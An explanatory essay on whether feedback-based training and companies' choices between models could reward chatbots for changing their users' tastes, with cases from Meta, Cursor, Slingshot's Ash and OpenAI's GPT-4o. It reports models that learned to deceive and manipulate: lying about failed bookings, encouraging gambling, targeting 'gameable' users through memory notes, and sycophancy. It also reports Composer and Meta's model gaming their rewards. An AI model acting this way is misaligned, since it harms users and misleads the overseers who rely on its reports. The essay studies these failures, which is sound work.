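∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)], with s drawn from P(s)

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes it, and R is the reward. Suggestions that earn a high reward become more likely. The distribution of situations, P(s), does not depend on the parameters θ. The formula therefore takes users as they are and includes only the direct term of the derivative, without the term for changed taste.

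Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Imagine a kind of suggestion that programmers accept 20% of the time at first, but 40% of the time once they are used to it. Each early suggestion earns −0.05 on average, and each later one would earn 0.15. Training would probably eliminate these suggestions before anyone got used to them.

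### Changes that would create a credit path

A company could add up the reward over all of a user's sessions. In the example with plain and warm answers, suppose the score covers two months with 100 answers in each. Plain answers throughout would earn 120 clicks. Warm answers in the first month and plain ones in the second would earn 50 + 80 = 130. Training that credits this total to all the answers that led to it will reward the chatbot for making its users more generous.

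Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define an objective of this kind for Pinterest, a service that recommends pictures:

expected value of the sum of γᵗ × Rₜ

Here Rₜ is 1 if the user returns within a set time after recommendation t and 0 otherwise, and γ determines how much later rewards count. The expected value averages over the ways the recommender and the user may respond to each other. If a recommendation changes what the user wants, that change affects all later terms.

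Pinterest does not train on this objective directly, because returns are rare, come late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation. Wang and colleagues looked instead for behaviour within a session that predicted whether people would come back. One of the resulting rewards adds up a user's actions, such as saving a picture, from the recommendation to the end of the session, and gives earlier actions more weight. It credits a recommendation for changing the user's interests during the session, but not for anything the user does in later sessions.

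A chatbot rewarded when users return gets the same reward whatever brought them back. Some people return because the chatbot solved their problem. Others may return because they have grown attached to it or now find other sources of advice less satisfying. If training credits the return to the earlier answers that caused such a change, it rewards the chatbot for changing that person. The reward also affects who gives later ratings, since it favours answers that keep people from leaving.

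Waiting for people to return slows training, so a developer may instead train a separate network to predict what they will do. Slingshot AI does this for Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) describe the network in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained it on the behaviour of real users to make 39 predictions, including whether the user will soon agree with the chatbot or gain an insight, and whether they will return within a certain number of days. A weighted sum of these predictions gives each possible answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer can therefore be rewarded immediately for an effect on the user that is predicted to appear only days later.

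Predictions of whether users would return hardly differed between answers. In simulated conversations, choosing answers by these predictions alone raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing by the combined score. Choosing answers only for how much users would agree with them achieved 95% of the combined score's gain. Answers chosen to win agreement or appreciation also led simulated users to write shorter messages that expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these users were disclosing less, not feeling better, so a chatbot can evidently improve a measure of its users' wellbeing by changing how much they reveal.

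In a live trial, the model trained on the combined score improved user retention and signs of progress in therapy. Training rewarded the model for getting people to return, but the trial doesn't show whether they returned because it had changed what they wanted or because it had helped them. Zhu and colleagues argue that people have to come back to benefit, and cite evidence that Ash users who engage more improve more. The predictions also reflect how people behaved with the chatbot that produced the data, so a single round of training can reward only the kinds of influence present in those data. With repeated rounds, a model could learn longer strategies, as happened in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

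A slower learning process can also run on top of a fast one. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), the slower process used simulated users' ratings of whole conversations to decide how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user, such as a child or an expert. It earned better overall ratings than fixed settings. A score covering several months with the same person could have rewarded lasting changes in that person's taste.

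### How memory can link past influence to present reward

Many chatbots now remember their users. Memory helps a model cater for a taste it has created, but memory alone doesn't make training reward the model for creating that taste. Training can reward this if memory keeps the chatbot's behaviour towards each person the same over time and training then compares ratings from different people.

Suppose the chatbot in the example remembers a style for each user, so half of them always get plain answers and half always get warm ones. After a month, plain answers get 60 clicks per 100 and warm answers get 70. If the company fits a reward model to these ratings and ignores users' histories, warm answers will seem better, and training will make the chatbot warmer with everyone. If both groups had the same history, warm answers would get ten fewer clicks per 100 than plain ones, but the earlier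 warm answers have added 20. The Q-learners that kept cooperating benefited from a similar link between their past and present moves.

The company could prevent this by asking each user to compare the two styles directly, in which case the plain answer would win.

Some companies might also train a small set of extra parameters for each person. Williams and colleagues expect this to make manipulation of users worse. Each set would learn only from the person it had already influenced, although ordinary updates would still credit each rating to the latest answer. If the company copied the most successful sets to other users, this would be a form of population-based training, which could reward those sets for making their users easier to please.

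Someone's past ratings can also determine whether their feedback is used for training at all. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, then discarding the ratings of people who don't choose the stronger one often enough, since they are probably clicking at random. If attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who chooses it only half the time would look careless, but they may have come to like the weaker model's style. Such a filter would remove some changes in taste from the training data and let others through.

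### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when it trains repeatedly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with some safety training, and used simulated users in place of real ones. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad, so users don't have to compare two answers. Each round had four steps:

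1. The current model talked to simulated users.
2. Another language model played the user and rated each of the model's responses from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as having a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. KTO made the responses in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely.

They repeated these rounds until ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered four kinds of situation, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them:

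| Situation | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it made the booking, or put the user off the idea |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | An answer to a question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

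This behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

Not all real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to give harmful answers to these users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using notes in a section labelled as the AI's memory, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

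The model learned to target gameable users even faster when they made up half of all users and the only clue in the notes was their favourite colour, with no mention of gullibility. When it had no clue before the conversation began, it had to rely on how each user replied, and it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between these models and the original. Adding safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking model stopped lying about its bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, since they would be annoyed to hear that the tool had failed.

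In most of these cases the model exploited raters as they already were. Simulated users judged by the same rules in every round, so nothing the model did in one round could make the next round's users easier to please. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because they associate tampering with deeper, more lasting effects, such as changes in people's preferences.

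The advice setting comes closer to rewarding a changed user. After the model's first response, the simulation decided whether the user went ahead with the harmful activity, such as trying online gambling. Users who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The conversation's score included these later ratings, and training applied that score to every response. Training therefore rewarded the first response for a choice by the user that raised later ratings. The four conditions for optimization pressure hold, except that the model changed the user's choice and experience more than their lasting taste.

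Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic because they decided in advance that harmful choices would lead to better ratings. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should have allowed more elaborate manipulation, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. An experiment on lasting changes in taste would have to keep the same simulated users from round to round and let their standards change in response to what they read.

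None of their users were real people. They cite a study from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the claim that training can exploit human raters, but it too concerns weaknesses the raters already had.

### What companies have disclosed

Meta and Cursor have described how they train models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Meta's method. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. The table compares these systems with Ash.

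| System | Who rates | How soon training uses the reaction | What the reward covers | Credit for changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Users who add a heart to an answer | After Meta fits a reward model to past reactions | One answer | No direct path |
| Cursor Tab | Programmers who accept or reject a suggestion | Within about two hours | A suggestion, and possibly others that follow from it | None in the published formula |
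| Cursor Composer | Programmers who keep or undo edits and send replies | Within about five hours | A period that Cursor has not disclosed | Impossible to tell |
| Ash | Users, through their messages and returns | After Slingshot AI trains a network to predict them | From the next few messages to several days | Possible if changed taste makes people return |

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of answers receive one. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million past answers, a tenth of which had one. It then trained two versions of its chatbot with this prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the prediction more weight in one version than in the other. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version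 with the lower weight got 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary model. The version with the higher weight got 28% more, or about 1.3 hearts per 1,000 answers.

The version with more hearts also said goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of answers with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. This is gaming without drift, because the goodbyes earned hearts through a habit that users already had. Both versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary model.

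Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with people coming back. Users whose share of hearted answers on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. But the chatbot was rewarded for predicted hearts, so a goodbye predicted to get a heart would be rewarded just as much if the user never returned. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as future signals. A reward for retention could give the chatbot credit for changes in its users that the reward for hearts leaves out.

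Meta's reward may also indirectly include some credit for past influence, as in the example with plain and warm answers. Hearts were especially common in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. People who use it in these ways probably receive warm answers day after day and may have become more generous with hearts as a result. The reward model received at most ten turns of the current conversation, so it could not separate the appeal of a warm answer from fondness that had built up over weeks. The published results don't allow an estimate of how much credit the reward includes for past influence.

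Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. After training on user feedback, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions was almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say the real reward is more complicated than their example, and accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The reward may therefore extend slightly beyond the current suggestion, but they do not describe any reward for a programmer's behaviour in later sessions.

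Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In live comparisons, training on this feedback made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to game the reward in at least two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures, and the second by changing the reward. Both tricks exploited the way Cursor calculated rewards and did not require any change in what programmers liked.

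Cursor has not disclosed the full reward or how long an edit must remain in the code to count as a success. That length of time matters because an agent that explains its work very confidently might make programmers less inclined to check it. If Cursor looks at the code after an hour, the agent can get credit only for an effect that begins within that hour, but if it looks after several weeks, the agent could also benefit from a more gradual loss of caution.

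The company is adapting its training to longer tasks, where a programmer might return only every few hours, and is exploring versions of the model for particular organizations. A version that served only one organization would learn entirely from people it had influenced. Even then, training would reward the model for changing their taste only if its earlier responses received some credit for their later ratings.

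Jackson and colleagues argue that models have more difficulty gaming this kind of training than gaming simulations, because real users are trying to get work done and will object when a model cheats. This argument is reasonable for tricks that users notice, and both of Composer's were easy to see once someone looked at how often it edited code or made invalid requests. But it is weaker for changes in the users themselves. If programmers gradually stopped checking Composer's work, more of its edits would remain in the code and fewer people would complain, so Cursor's figures would improve.

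## How developers' choices between models can reward changed users

Suppose Cursor tested two new agents and one made the programmers using it less careful. That agent's figures would look better, so Cursor might well keep it and drop the other. The company's choice would then have rewarded the agent for making people careless, even though no training update had. Choosing between finished models is an outer loop around training, like population-based training but slower and run by people.

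Some choices between models cannot reward a model for changing its users. During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on their tests. The public has not used any of these copies, so none of them can gain from changing the public's taste. On public leaderboards, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. A popular chatbot may have changed those visitors' taste over a year, but a rival that writes in the same style will benefit equally.

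In an A/B test, the company gives two versions to separate groups of users and compares the results, so each version's score comes from people who have been using that version. Decisions to keep or retire an old model also depend on its own users' responses, and those who remain have often used it for months or years.

### Shared raters and separate groups

The earlier example of style and taste shows how much this difference matters. Raters' approval was −(x − t)² + b × t, where x is the amount of formatting a chatbot uses and t is the amount raters like best. Here b is 0.5, so raters become more generous as they come to like formatting, and there is no longer a penalty for moving away from the default style. Taste (t) starts at 0, and the company has two candidate models, with styles (x) of 0.2 and 0.3.

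If the same raters judge both candidates, the scores are −0.04 and −0.09, and 0.2 wins whatever the value of b.

Now suppose two separate groups each use one candidate for a while before the company looks at the scores. Each group's taste moves halfway towards the style it has been reading, to 0.1 for one group and 0.15 for the other. The scores are then

style 0.2: −(0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04

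style 0.3: −(0.3 − 0.15)² + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0525

and 0.3 wins. Yet nobody in either group prefers it, as a full set of scores shows.

| Style | Approval from people used to 0.2 | Approval from people used to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0725 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0525 |

Both groups still approve more of the 0.2 candidate. The A/B test doesn't show this because it compares 0.04 with 0.0525, which come from different people. The candidate with more formatting fits its users' taste slightly worse than the 0.2 candidate fits its own users' taste, but it has made its users generous enough to outweigh that. If b were less than 0.25, the extra generosity would be too small and the 0.2 candidate would win.

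The result also depends on when the company measures. On the first day of the trial, before anyone's taste has changed, the two groups give the same scores as shared raters would. An average of the first and last days still favours 0.2, which scores 0 against about −0.019 for 0.3. For 0.3 to win, the company would have to give the last day more than 80% of the weight. A short trial therefore mostly rewards what people already like, because it leaves less time for changed taste to affect the scores.

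Repeating the process with a wide range of candidates would keep taste moving. If taste currently stands at t, the style that wins after one period in separate groups is

t + b

With b = 0.5, the winning model always uses more formatting than people currently like, and their taste for formatting rises by 0.25 after its release. With b = −0.5, the winning model uses less, and their taste falls by 0.25. Unlike ordinary retraining, selection between separate groups moves taste in whichever direction makes people easier to please.

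A company could run a long trial and still avoid this by asking each group to judge both styles at the end, or by swapping the groups before measuring. Krueger and colleagues tested the second remedy, which they call context swapping. In the table, 0.2 wins within both groups.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns among the things the company measures in its A/B tests. Side-by-side comparisons come closest to the shared raters in the example. Clicks and usage patterns are more like scores from separate groups.

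### How strong the selection could be

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how far such choices could change a series of models. Suppose a company compares ten candidates and keeps the one with the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much the candidates differ. Suppose also that the candidates vary in how much lasting influence they have on taste, and that this influence has a correlation of 0.1 with the score. The expected rise in influence in each round is then

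0.1 × 1.54 × share of the trait passed on

or about 0.15 standard deviations if the next generation fully inherits the trait.

A rise of this size is hard to notice. The winner would have more influence than the average candidate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the company picked at random. Selection should matter more than chance in the long run, because it consistently pushes influence up, while chance can raise or lower it. After ten rounds, selection would have added about 1.5 standard deviations, but chance alone would typically have moved influence by about three in either direction. The effect of selection would not match that of chance until about the 42nd round, which would take seven years for a company with a release every two months.

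Ten times as many candidates would raise the gain per round only from 0.15 to 0.25, because the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Strengthening the correlation would help more, since doubling it doubles the gain. Longer trials with separate groups could strengthen it by giving changed taste more time to affect the score.

The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and even a measured correlation could overstate the reward for changing users. A warm style might please people immediately and also change what they like later. The company would then be selecting for the immediate pleasure, and the later influence would be a side effect. To isolate the reward, the company could also have people who had never used the candidates score them. Any correlation that remained in those scores could not be due to changed users. One standard deviation may also be small in practice,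 since candidates for the same release share most of their training.

*Non-myopia stories* treats engineers' adjustments to a training setup as a weak outer loop, and leaves open whether they supply enough "bits of optimization" to produce long-term behaviour. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one model out of ten supplies about 3.3 bits. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year. If each was chosen as the best of ten candidates, the choices supplied about 17 bits in total, enough to single out one possibility in 100,000. A detailed plan for changing people's taste would probably take far more than 17 bits to specify, so these choices could hardly build one from nothing. They could strengthen a simple tendency that some candidates already had, such as warmth.

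The reply to this objection is that companies make many more choices than releases. They decide which data to use, what to reward and which training methods to keep, and the effects could add up to a good deal of selection. OpenAI, for example, describes testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one updated model. But only some of this selection can reward changed users. A test on a fixed list of questions doesn't reward a model for influencing people, however often the company repeats it.

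The selection that does involve users may also cover only a few candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that, for one update, OpenAI used intelligence and safety scores to cut many candidates to a handful before any users tried them. If four remained, the best would on average be only about one standard deviation above the mean, so with the same correlation of 0.1, the gain would fall to about 0.10 standard deviations.

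Gains also accumulate only if later models inherit them. For each update, OpenAI starts new training from a model that has only learned to predict text, so the new version need not contain the previous one's final parameters. But existing models write some of the example answers that the new version learns to imitate, which could pass on their style. OpenAI can also reuse data and reward signals that worked well before.

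### The update to GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

When training the model, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such a reward normally favours what people already like. This and other changes each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

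OpenAI based its decision to release the update partly on an A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winner was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI still released HH because the people who tried it had responded well.

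A model can raise its daily return rate by changing people. Whether someone opens ChatGPT on Thursday depends partly on what happened on Wednesday, and in an A/B test both days may count towards the same version. If HH's praise made people want more praise than they used to, they would have come back more often, which would have helped HH beat the other candidates and met all four conditions for a rewarded change. Such changes can begin quickly. In 2024, some outside testers with early access to a new ChatGPT voice told it "I'll miss you" as the testing ended.

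But people who had always enjoyed flattery would also have come back to HH. The teams that investigated the failure concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. A liking for flattery also seems to be common. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in *Science* in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. Existing taste is therefore enough to explain why HH won. A growing lead in daily returns during the trial would be better evidence that HH changed its users, but OpenAI's account gives neither the daily figures nor the length of the trial.

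Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as HH reached them, and OpenAI soon went back to GG, a version from late March. The users in the trial had liked HH, so a small A/B test evidently did not predict how the most vocal users would react.

GG had the same fault to a lesser degree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still preferred GG to an earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. If GG's flattery then changed what its users liked, the change played no part in OpenAI's choice and was a side effect of it.

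### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and began to remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no transition period. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes one post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Others complained that the change had disrupted their work.

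*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers also cancelled their subscriptions. On August 8, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later, it was available again to all paying users.

Restoring GPT-4o rewarded it for its users' loyalty much more directly than an A/B test does. OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o, but brought GPT-4o back because its users demanded it. Many of them had used it as ChatGPT's default for over a year. Their attachment to GPT-4o helped only that model, whereas a general taste for bullet points would have helped any chatbot that used them, including GPT-5.

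Some users clearly had such a bond. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from August 8 and 9, and found that people often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Nobody can feel this way about a model before using it, so part of what OpenAI responded to was a change that GPT-4o had helped to cause. If the bond also led people to approve of answers they would once have judged more harshly, then their taste had changed, the change helped to keep the model that caused it in service, and all four conditions were true for these users.

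Others may have wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than a change in taste. Someone who had always liked warm, talkative chatbots could have disliked GPT-5 from its first answer because it seemed colder, in which case restoring GPT-4o rewarded an existing taste. People who had built their prompts and routines around GPT-4o had changed their habits more than their taste. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and found GPT-5 different enough to get in the way. The posts are not enough to estimate how common each reason was, because people who complain in public are not typical of all users.

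Restoring a finished model doesn't change its parameters, so the decision could affect later models only through what OpenAI copied from GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a revised personality, gave more help with creative ideas and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. This resembles the copying step in population-based training, except that OpenAI copied aspects of a style instead of parameters. If the warmth that people asked for had also formed their bond with GPT-4o, the later models may have inherited a tendency to form such bonds.

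GPT-4o stayed for about six more months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that its successors now had the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Fortune also reported that users protested again, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

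The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people were attached to GPT-4o. After August 2025, only paying customers could choose it in ChatGPT, so most of its former users could not show a preference for it. Still, the retirement shows that this kind of selection has limits, because a loyal minority could delay the model's removal but not prevent it once most usage had moved elsewhere.

A public campaign also gives more weight than an A/B test does to strong feelings in a few people. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if a model had turned all of them from people who never came back into daily users, the overall return rate would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss. An average is more sensitive to slight changes in many people, such as a little less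 patience with unfriendly answers.

### Retention and satisfaction in later decisions

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week after the failed update, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people enjoy at first but soon find tiresome. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also gives users' changed taste more time to affect the score, as in the example with two candidates.

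OpenAI repeated the aim three months later in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable interpretation of many returns, but people would also return more often if they came to find it harder to make decisions alone. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives returns when choosing between candidate models.

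Business goals can add to that weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal applied to the whole product, so OpenAI could have met it with new features or better marketing. If it influenced which models OpenAI chose, it would have favoured those that users came back to, for whatever reason.

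OpenAI has also kept using feedback on style. It said that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Much of that feedback presumably came from people who had used earlier versions of ChatGPT. The new model could therefore adapt to a taste that earlier models had helped to form, but this would not reward those models for forming it.

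After the April update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with honesty or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. These checks should stop a candidate that wins through obvious flattery. But they don't change how the A/B test is scored, so a candidate that passes them could still gain by changing its users in a way that no check covers.

OpenAI also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. Volunteers are likely to be keen users of earlier models, and may prefer what those models have made them used to. Their opinions would help find faults, but would be a poor substitute for the opinions of people who had seen less of ChatGPT.

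Some later decisions have gone against what users seem to enjoy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor by more than two thirds. In October 2026, OpenAI updated the model for users on its free and cheapest plans, partly to make it less flattering. If most people prefer flattering answers, a company that chose models by satisfaction alone would have had little reason to do this. In a lawsuit the same month, Arizona's attorney general accused OpenAI of concealing features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform. Even if OpenAI did want to retain users, that wouldn't show that its models gained by changing them.

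Also in October 2026, as Tom's Guide reported, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The models are now supposed to adapt their tone to each user's preferences. A model that does this will change its style as users' tastes change, which a model held to fixed rules would not do. ChatGPT may therefore cater more quickly to tastes it has helped create, though that alone would not reward it for creating them.

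## What is known about changing human taste, and how to find its cause

A reward for changing raters matters only if chatbots do change them. Researchers could test this directly by having people judge a fixed set of answers, use a chatbot for a year and then judge the same answers again. Most research so far has measured other things, such as what people like on one occasion, how they behave afterwards or what they say they want. Each of these can change without a change in rater taste, and vice versa.

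### Liking flattery in a single conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford experiments on flattery that Tom's Guide described. The researchers first compared 11 language models with people who had given advice on similar problems, and found that the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

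Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. Some participants received an answer that endorsed one side's behaviour in a conflict, and others received one that disapproved of it. Participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to make amends, and 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

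The quality ratings measure how much people liked an answer at one time. People changed their minds about the conflict, but the experiments did not test whether they also changed their minds about what makes a good answer. The unflattering answer told people they had behaved badly, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. Persuasion may also have contributed, since people who have just been convinced they were right will probably find the answer that convinced them more accurate. Carroll and colleagues warned of this kind of influence within a single response.

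### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a change in taste. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant got one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. The researchers controlled the warmth by adding a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the network's internal activity in larger or smaller amounts.

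In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and changed little.

Some of this is probably a change in taste, because the same people kept rating the same version of the model. But they rated a new conversation each time, and the conversations themselves may have become less engaging if the chatbot kept making the same kind of joke. Participants also rated only the version they were using. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by showing everyone the same warm and cold answers at the beginning and end of the month.

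The change in engagingness ratings went against the warm chatbots, but after four weeks their users were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than users of the cold ones. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no clear effect a month later. A longer trial would therefore weaken the reward for warmth if the developer used engagingness ratings, but might strengthen it if the developer counted returning users.

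Exposure to AI may also affect people's attitudes to human company. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The paper notes that they chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) concludes from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks that flattering AI makes dealing with people less rewarding over time. Such effects could change who uses and rates chatbots, even if nobody's preference between two answers changes.

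### Two years of stable descriptions

People's descriptions of what they want from AI seem to have changed little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in November 2023 for the public dataset PRISM. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

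This is evidence against a large change in what people say they value, but raters often reward things they don't mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the original PRISM ratings. The ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, as to the researchers' measures of the qualities it had asked about. People's stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Someone could therefore ask for clear and factual answers in both years but have come to think of bullet points as clear by the second.

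People may also agree too readily with a preference that someone else presents as theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The comparison with *PRISM-X* is loose because its participants had written the statements they saw, but their agreement may partly reflect the same readiness.

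*PRISM-X* also includes evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. The researchers trained a small model on the 2023 ratings and tested it on the returning participants in 2025. In a blind choice between first answers from four models, participants picked the trained model 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same model without the extra training. People therefore still liked what they had rewarded two years earlier. But the trained model wrote longer answers, which explained much of its advantage, and the test cannot show whether the taste for length grew or shrank between 2023 and 2025.

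### Changes in writing

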